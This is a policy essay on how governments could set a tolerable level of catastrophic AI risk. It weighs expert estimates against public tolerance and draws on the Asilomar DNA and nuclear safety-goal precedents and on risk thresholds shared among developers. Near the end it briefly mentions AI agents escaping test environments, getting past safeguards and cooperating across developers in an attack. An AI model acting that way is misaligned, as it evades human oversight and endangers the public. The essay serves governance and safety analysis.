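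A regulator can't assume that people who aren't alarmed about AI are confused. Someone who has heard the arguments and still puts the chance of extinction from AI well below 1% agrees with the median superforecaster.

Even an informed majority may lack the authority to accept a risk for everybody. Democracies do let majorities expose dissenters to danger, for example by raising a speed limit or going to war. The dissenters had a vote, they share in the benefits, and they can campaign to reverse the decision. Nobody can reverse a decision after extinction, so a bare majority seems too little to accept that risk. Many countries already require more than a bare majority to change their constitutions.

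Refusing the risk can also harm a minority. If most people vote to delay a model for five years, a sick child whom the model could have helped may die, and her family can't reverse that loss. This is a strong objection to treating caution as the neutral choice. After a delay, though, the rest of the population can still change its mind, which would be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

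Foreigners have a stronger complaint than domestic dissenters because they never had a vote. Even a 60% majority of Americans would be about 2.4% of the people exposed to a global catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks. Most of those people live outside the countries that build the leading models.

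International law already limits what a country may accept on its neighbours' behalf. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State. It ruled that no country has the right to let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. Approval of the fumes by Canadian voters would have made no difference to the farmers across the border. The case concerned damage that had already happened rather than a small chance of damage, so it supports the principle more than any particular limit on risk.

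The earlier argument for giving future people a trustee was that they can't vote or sue. A legislature could instruct its regulator to act as that trustee and to consider foreigners' interests. The regulator could then set stricter rules than today's voters ask for, without claiming to know better than those voters what they want for themselves.

### Four combinations of estimate and tolerance

So far both groups have had the same tolerance. Now suppose that they differ on both judgments. Experts estimate that a planned model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and they would tolerate 2%. The public estimates 1% and would tolerate 0.1%. (All four numbers are invented.) Dividing an estimate by a tolerance shows how far the developer must reduce the risk before release:

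| | Expert tolerance (2%) | Public tolerance (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert estimate (5%)** | 2.5-fold reduction | 50-fold reduction |
| **Public estimate (1%)** | No reduction | 10-fold reduction |

The experts' estimate of the risk is five times as high as the public's, yet the public's own judgments lead to the stricter rule. The developer would have to cut the risk 2.5-fold if experts both estimated it and set the acceptable level, but 10-fold if the public did both. Leaving both judgments to alarmed experts may therefore produce a weaker rule than voters want.

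In this example, using the experts' risk estimate instead of the public's makes the rule 5 times stricter, while using the public's risk tolerance instead of the experts' makes it 20 times stricter. A regulator who selected the best experts to estimate the risk and then let them set the tolerance too would be delegating the more important decision.

A rule that combined the public's estimate of the risk with the experts' tolerance would let the developer release the model as it is, even though both groups would refuse it. The experts think the risk is 2.5 times what they would tolerate, and the public thinks it is 10 times what they would tolerate. The model would pass only because the rule uses the judgment that each group is less qualified to make. Nobody would openly propose such a rule, but a lobbyist could get the same result by telling legislators that ordinary people think a disaster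 is unlikely and that leading scientists consider some risk worth taking.

The remaining combination, which pairs the experts' risk estimate with the public's tolerance, follows from Sunstein's principle that democracies should respond to people's values but not to their errors. If the experts' estimate is right and 0.1% reflects what people value, the regulator should require a 50-fold reduction in risk. Neither group asked for that, but one can still defend it on democratic grounds as what the public would want if it believed the experts.

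That defence assumes people would keep the same tolerance after learning the facts, and they might not. They may have chosen 0.1% because they thought reaching it would require a 10-fold reduction and take a year. If it required a 50-fold reduction and took fifteen years, some would probably accept more risk to have the model sooner.

The public may also underestimate the model's benefits. In the formula given at the start, tolerance rises in proportion to the expected benefit. Suppose experts convinced people that the model would bring four times the benefit they had expected. If the public's aversion to risk stayed the same, its tolerance would rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the required reduction in risk would fall from 50-fold to 12.5-fold. Experts who correct the public's estimate of the risk should also correct its estimate of the benefits, though developers have an interest in exaggerating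 them.

So experts should forecast both benefits and harms, and the public should decide how much risk to tolerate after hearing those forecasts. The regulator has to commit to this division of roles before it sees any numbers. Otherwise it could choose anything from no reduction in risk to a 50-fold reduction and claim to have consulted both groups.

### The precedent of recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a similar situation in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. Few people outside the field knew there was anything to fear. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter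 asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks better.

In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with some lawyers and journalists. The scientists couldn't measure the risk, so they sorted experiments by how dangerous each seemed and matched each level of danger with precautions. These ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments and resume the rest. The organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda.

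The scientists at Asilomar estimated the risk and also decided how much of it was acceptable. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines for the scientists it funded.

That summer, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier permitted experiments. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings, and the city council called for a pause in such work. The city then set up a review board of local residents, none of whom did this kind of research. Its members included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. The board spent months hearing from scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines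 with additional safeguards, and the council made the recommendations law the following month.

The board heard scientists disagree about the danger, then decided on what conditions the city would accept it. It didn't calculate its own probability of an epidemic. This is fairly close to the division of labour that the four-way table supports, although the board never stated its tolerance as a number.

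By this time many biologists had become less worried, while the residents who crowded into the hearings had only just heard of the danger and were becoming more worried. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it.

The feared epidemics never happened. Government scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found the DNA far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s, and in 1982 the United States approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

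The precautions were a sensible response to what scientists knew in 1974, although a sceptic can fairly cite this as a case in which alarmed experts were wrong about their own field. The precautions delayed some experiments by a few years, and regulators loosened them as the evidence came in. The scientists also asked to restrict their own work, so they are unlikely to have invented the danger for gain.

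AI regulators would find this precedent hard to copy. Scientists could test their main fear on mice, but nobody can safely test whether an AI system would take over. The NIH could withhold grants from laboratories that broke the guidelines, whereas AI developers raise their money from investors. The board represented Cambridge, but an escaped bacterium could have spread beyond the city, so its decision also involved risks to outsiders, as a national decision about AI would.

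### When officials are calmer than both groups

Sometimes neither experts nor the public decide, because the government is less worried than either. In 2026 President Trump called warnings about AI a hoax and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In October's ABC poll, about two-thirds of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Even before Trump's second term, in the 2024 surveys that McClain and colleagues describe, 62% of US adults and 53% of experts weren't confident that the government would regulate AI effectively.

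The administration has sometimes been less relaxed than the president has sounded. In June 2026 it applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, though only after the company had released them, as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* points out.

There is a respectable argument that an elected government may overrule both experts and the public. In 1774 the politician Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgment, and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. Ministers, unlike AI researchers, have to weigh AI against defence, jobs and hospitals. They may also have secret intelligence about China's progress that pollsters can't share with respondents. If officials had deferred every time experts and the public were both alarmed, they would have banned some useful technologies.

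An election gives a government the authority to set a risk tolerance, but it can't make an estimate correct. A president who calls the warnings a hoax is making a claim about the facts, which needs evidence that outside experts can examine. A president could instead accept the experts' estimate and argue that being ahead of China is worth the danger. That would be a judgment about tolerance, which voters could share or reject. In the invented example, a government that accepted the experts' 5% estimate and did nothing would be tolerating 50 times as much risk as the public would, and 2.5 times as much as the experts would.

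Its mandate to do so would be weak. Voters choose a president for many reasons, and in the poll Jain describes, only 6% named human extinction from AI as one of their top two issues. Trump also won his second term in 2024, well before the break-in at Hugging Face.

People can correct a government that overrules them by being too strict, as American drivers did with the seat-belt device, but they may not be able to correct one that is too lax about an irreversible danger. A government should therefore need better evidence to dismiss a warning that experts and the public share than to act on it, though patients waiting for a treatment could reasonably ask it to take no longer than necessary.

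Governments may not stay calm about AI risk. The experts and superforecasters in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a median 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasters who expected it to take longer argued that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action. If they are right, developers will continue to set the risk tolerance themselves.

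## How to combine expert estimates and public tolerances in one decision

A government that wants to judge AI models by experts' risk estimates and the public's risk tolerance has to assign responsibility for each. Specialists can make the estimates. The government could plausibly set the tolerance in four ways: through a legislature, an expert agency following a standard set in law, a referendum, or a mini-public (a group of citizens chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations).

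### Four bodies that could set the tolerance

| | Legislature | Expert agency | Mini-public | Referendum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can call experts, but has little time | Highest | Good after several weeks of evidence | Uneven |
| Authority | Strong, from elections | Only what the law gives it | Weak unless a law adopts its decision | Strong |
| Speed | Usually slow | Fast once the standard exists | Months | Slow, and slow to revise |
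| Resistance to capture | Exposed to donors and lobbyists | Exposed to the industry it works with | Hard to lobby, but organisers control the evidence | Exposed to campaign spending |
| People outside the electorate | No vote | Only if the law protects them | Could have seats | No vote |

A referendum suits this question least. Voters can only answer yes or no, but a tolerance is a number, and someone who votes against a limit of 0.1% may want 0.01% or 1%. Political groups had already raised more than $100 million to support pro-AI candidates in 2026, and a national vote on AI risk would attract at least as much money. The United States also has no procedure for a national referendum.

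Agency officials know the most, but they are unelected, and many come from the industry or hope to work there later. Members of a mini-public are harder to influence in advance because nobody knows who they will be. But they are also unelected, and voters can't remove them if they choose badly.

Unlike the others, a mini-public can be drawn by lot from a population of any size, including the whole world, so one on AI could seat people from Kenya and Brazil alongside Americans. Their recommendation wouldn't bind Congress, but Congress could use it instead of guessing what risks people in other countries might accept.

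A mini-public could hear the experts' forecasts and recommend a risk limit, the legislature could vote on it, and an agency could apply it to each model. The legislature could choose a different limit, but it would have to publicly explain why.

### Why analysis and discussion need each other

In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended that agencies keep the scientific assessment of a risk separate from the policy decision. By 1996 the council thought this was not enough on its own. Its report *Understanding Risk* recommends an "analytic-deliberative process", in which specialists' analysis and discussion among everyone with a stake in the decision inform each other from the start.

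Discussion helps when people's values conflict, and the National Academies argue that it is just as important for understanding the risk. They point out that scientists already rely on it when they review one another's papers. Non-scientists may also have essential information. A decision that somebody has to make should drive the process, because risk analyses sometimes answer questions that are of no use to the people who commissioned them.

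For AI, the process could work like this:

1. The legislature names the decision, such as how large a yearly chance of mass death to allow from AI models.
2. Citizens, specialists and people who run vulnerable services list the harms to study. A hospital manager might add an attack that disables every ambulance dispatcher in a region.
3. Specialists estimate how likely each harm is and explain where they disagree.
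4. Citizens question the estimates. If someone asks what would happen if the attack came during a flu epidemic, the specialists calculate that too.
5. Once further questions stop changing the estimates, the citizens say how much risk they would accept, for what benefits, and why.

This brings citizens and specialists together, though their roles can stay separate. Citizens' questions can change what the specialists calculate, but the specialists still make the estimates.

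The National Academies concede that concerns about whether such a process is practical are legitimate, and they advise matching it to the needs of each decision. An agency couldn't go through all five steps for every new AI model, but a government could do so every few years to set the tolerance, then leave the agency to compare each model with it.

There is little evidence that the process leads to better decisions. The National Academies admit that nobody carefully evaluated many of their examples, and that there is no clear definition of success. The main argument for the process is that without it, specialists choose which harms to count and the public first hears about those choices when they are hard to change.

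### The nuclear safety goals of 1986

American nuclear regulators have already tried to express public tolerance for risk as a number, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes. In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" of public health from nuclear plants but didn't define it, which left the regulator to decide how much risk was tolerable. For decades the regulator judged plants by their engineering and never stated how much risk remained.

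After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear regulator to explain its safety philosophy, and in 1980 the regulator's advisory committee proposed numerical limits. Industry groups made proposals too. Chauncey Starr, whose study of everyday risks started the debate about revealed preferences, suggested an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the level of risk he thought people normally accept.

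In 1981 the regulator held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published draft goals for comment in 1982, revised them in 1983, and then tested them for two years without using them to license any plant. Its staff compared the goals with some past decisions and found them generally consistent, although the result depended on how the staff treated uncertainty.

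The final version, from August 1986, contains two numerical limits:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

About five Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year at that time, so the first limit, 0.1% of that risk, comes to about one in two million a year. The commission chose 0.1% because it thought people living near a plant would then have no special reason to worry. Many industry commenters had wanted 1%. Workshops and written comments attract people who already follow a subject, so the commission had little evidence of what a typical neighbour would accept.

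The sharpest criticism came from the advisory committee that had started the project. It feared that cost-benefit calculations would dominate safety decisions, and saw no adequate guidance on what to do when estimates were highly uncertain. It also pointed out that the cancer limit, although written for a population, actually limited each individual's risk, because it didn't depend on how many people were exposed.

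That last point matters a great deal for AI. If 5,000 people live within a mile of a plant, an annual risk of one in two million per person means one expected death every 400 years. If eight billion people are exposed to an AI catastrophe, the same individual risk means 4,000 expected deaths a year. A regulator who copied the nuclear limit would treat both situations as equally safe. The committee's 1980 proposal included limits on total deaths, with some extra weight for accidents that killed many people at once, but the commission left such limits out.

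The goals also exclude sabotage, on the ground that nobody had a basis for measuring its risk. Deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of AI, so excluding it would leave out much of the risk the limit is meant to control.

*Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a staff paper for the commission, explains that the goals were not a regulation and mainly influenced how officials decided whether to require improvements at existing plants. The advisory committee broadly agreed with this limited role. It wanted the commission to use the goals to check whether its rules were strict enough, and to judge individual plants by those rules.

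### Whether participants decide or only advise

AI companies have experimented with consulting the public, though seldom about how much risk to accept. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an exercise the non-profit ran with OpenAI that June. One thousand Americans, selected to match the population in age, sex, income and region, voted on what matters most for making AI safe. They chose between two statements at a time and could add their own. Software ranked the statements by how often each won.

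The winning statement was that people should fully understand AI models and not rely too heavily on something they don't understand. Calls for regulation also did well, and a proposal to drop the rules and let AI "run wild" came last of 136. The organisers sorted the statements into 15 types of concern, and those about oversight, public understanding and governance ranked highest. Statements about advanced AI, including AI agents taking over, ranked sixth. The method shows which concerns people put first, but not what chance of a takeover they would tolerate.

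Six participants then discussed the findings with OpenAI, which had promised to consider the results and respond. In its response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance on AI needed better testing and clearer explanation. It also listed related work under way and said it was committed to research in line with the recommendations. It didn't announce any specific change to its models or policies.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for judging how much power such exercises give people. The right-hand column applies it to a limit on AI risk:

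| Level | Role of the democratic process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A regulator sets the limit alone |
| 1 | Informs | Citizens advise, and the regulator interprets the advice as it likes |
| 2 | Specifies | Citizens write the limit, which takes effect unless the regulator amends or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance |
| 3 | Binds | The regulator must adopt the limit if it is feasible |
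| 4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever, say, a model passes a certain test |
| 5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to use these processes |

By these definitions, the 2023 exercise was at level 1. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI was also at level 1. In it, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI model to follow. Anthropic edited the principles, trained a research model on them, and later used one clause to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues also put Meta's Community Forums on AI at level 1, because the forums only inform the company's policies.

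Companies can choose to give outsiders more power. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual social media posts, which puts that part of its work at level 4. But Meta didn't design the board to represent the public, so a high level doesn't guarantee that ordinary people have a say.

Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger moral case for handing over a decision when it affects third parties who can't easily opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the effort. They suggest that the safety thresholds a model must meet before release may fit this description. They also warn that binding an organisation to the result of a badly run process can be dangerous.

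Level 2 seems the best fit for a risk tolerance. At level 1, a government could listen to the citizens and change nothing. At level 3, a few hundred unelected people could commit everyone else to an irreversible risk. At level 2, a mini-public's limit might become law after 90 days unless the legislature voted to amend it. Legislators would keep the final say, but they couldn't block the limit by ignoring it.

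### Turning the tolerance into a rule

Once a legislature has set a tolerance, a regulator can write it as a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm. The alternative is a capability threshold, like the tiers in the EU's Code of Practice. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the arguments for and against risk thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they directly limit risk, which is what people care about. A capability threshold may restrict a harmless ability and miss a dangerous one. Risk thresholds also put different dangers on the same scale, so a regulator can avoid accidentally being far stricter about hacking than about biological weapons. A company that has fixed its threshold in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Because the threshold doesn't prescribe particular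 safeguards, companies can adopt better ones as they invent them.

The main argument against a numerical risk limit is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. A company that must stay below a limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes such an estimate hard to refute. General-purpose models have so many uses that a regulator must decide which consequences a developer should answer for. Finally, someone has to choose the limit, and other industries don't share one that could be copied. The yearly probability that their regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

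Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the risk thresholds.

An example shows how to get from one kind of threshold to the other (all the numbers are invented). Suppose one developer may add at most one in a million a year to the risk of a biological attack that kills huge numbers of people. Analysts think there is a 1% chance each year that a capable group will attempt such an attack using the developer's model. The added risk is

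0.01 × s × u

where s is the chance that the group gets past the model's safeguards, and u is the amount by which the model's help raises its chance of success. To stay within the limit, s × u must be no more than one in 10,000.

| How much the model's help adds (u) | Highest allowed chance of getting past the safeguards (s) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 100%, so no safeguards are needed |
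| 1 percentage point | 1% |
| 10 percentage points | 0.1% |

The capability threshold should be where u passes 0.01 points, because the developer needs safeguards above that level. No one can measure such a small difference directly, so analysts would have to choose a test result that they think corresponds to it, such as the model successfully guiding trained biologists through a harmless version of one difficult step.

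The answer depends on the estimated 1% chance of an attempt. If the true chance is 10%, the safeguards have to be ten times as reliable. Intelligence agencies know more about would-be attackers, and developers know more about their models, so neither can do this calculation well without the other.

Because risk estimates are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A developer could then cite the uncertainty to release a model whose estimated risk exceeds its threshold. To limit this, they suggest requiring the developer in such cases either to notify the regulator, which might have the power to veto the release, or to arrange further tests by outsiders.

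Many industries also use two limits instead of one. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For AI, the legislature could set both limits and let the agency judge what is reasonable between them.

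### Sharing the limit among developers

A tolerance for the whole industry doesn't specify how much risk each company may create. In an invented example, a legislature allows AI developers a combined one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. If ten developers share that limit equally, each may create a risk of one in 100,000 a year.

A yearly limit of one in 10,000 sounds strict, but the risk adds up. Over 75 years, roughly a lifetime, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

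1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁷⁵ ≈ 0.75%

That lifetime risk is not far below the 1% risk that half of the Australians in the Queensland survey refused to accept, even in return for longer lives and a stable climate. Each person's yearly risk of death would be one in 100,000, about 20 times the American limit for people living near a nuclear plant. Legislators should therefore see both the yearly and lifetime figures before they vote. To keep the lifetime risk to 0.1%, they would have to set the yearly limit at about one in 75,000 for the industry and about one in 750,000 for each developer.

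The number of developers can change too. If ten more companies entered the market and each was allowed the same one in 100,000 risk, the lifetime risk would double to about 1.5%. If the original ten kept the whole allowance, newcomers could not enter. The regulator could shrink everyone's share as companies arrived, keep some of the allowance in reserve, or let companies buy shares from one another, as some governments do with pollution permits. Trading would favour the richest developers, but it would also reward a company for making its models safer than its share required.

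Each developer then has to divide its share among dangers. The nuclear advisory committee supported the principle that no single issue should account for more than about 10% of any limit. For one of the ten developers, that would mean at most one in a million a year for biological attacks, the figure in the earlier example. Dividing a limit too finely can waste effort, though. American space regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for the debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They replaced these with a single limit of one in 10,000 for all three. The total is almost the same, but a company can now offset a little more of one danger with less of another.

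Time limits create a similar problem. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would suit companies' planning but could exclude a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A regulator could avoid this by counting all the harm that a year's releases might eventually cause.

Fixed shares also make a rival's recklessness a poor excuse. If a developer may count only the risk it adds to whatever its competitors are about to do, every company can call its own contribution small. With a fixed share, each company has to stay within one in 100,000 whatever the others do. But some risks can't be assigned to a single company, such as agents from two developers cooperating in an attack that neither could carry out alone. Adding up ten separate estimates would miss those risks, which is a good reason to keep part of the allowance in reserve.

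### Where the arrangement could fail

A consultation may have no power. Participants in the 2023 exercise heard that it would inform decisions at leading AI companies, but it ended in a written response with no specific commitment. People who give up several weekends for a mini-public and see nothing change will be less willing to serve again. A government should say before the first meeting what it will do with the recommendation, and by when.

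Sponsors can also set the agenda. The Collective Intelligence Project's staff wrote 92 of the 136 statements that people voted on in 2023, and removed one participant's view that humanity "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL" because nobody could act on it. That was reasonable for a project about how to test AI models, and the organisers published their criteria. The five most popular statements all came from participants, so the staff evidently didn't decide the winners. But a mini-public on risk tolerance must be able to answer that no risk is acceptable, and a developer that paid for it would have an interest in leaving that option out. An independent body should therefore write the questions, and participants should be free to add to them.

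It may be impossible to check whether developers respect the limit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of nuclear safety practices, describes two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that the newer one was about 13 times as likely to have an accident, then recalculated and found it only twice as likely. If estimates for nearly identical reactors can change that much, a regulator can't tell whether an AI developer's risk is one in 100,000 or one in 10,000. Experience won't show which is right either, because even at the higher figure, ten developers would probably go 75 years without a catastrophe.

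A regulator can count the events that might lead up to a catastrophe, such as agents escaping from test environments or getting past safeguards, and tighten the rules if they happen more often than a developer predicted. To make estimates harder to manipulate, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release. An assessor who sees only one step would find it difficult to keep the overall risk estimate below the limit.

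Decisions may also come too late. The American nuclear regulator took almost six years to get from its advisers' first proposal to a final policy. That policy was for reactors that run for decades, whereas leading AI developers release new models several times a year. Ovadya and colleagues accept that democratic processes can be very slow, but think better methods could make them faster. Using the slow process only to set the tolerance would also help, because the tolerance needn't change whenever a new model appears. The agency could update the capability thresholds every few months as tests improved.

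The law also needs a rule for the period when people are still deliberating over the limit. If developers may release models until a limit is set, they have a reason to delay it. Making them wait instead would deprive patients and other users of the models in the meantime and give opponents of AI a reason to prolong the deliberation. A temporary limit with an expiry date would reduce both problems, provided that the legislature chose it before anyone knew which company's model it would affect first.
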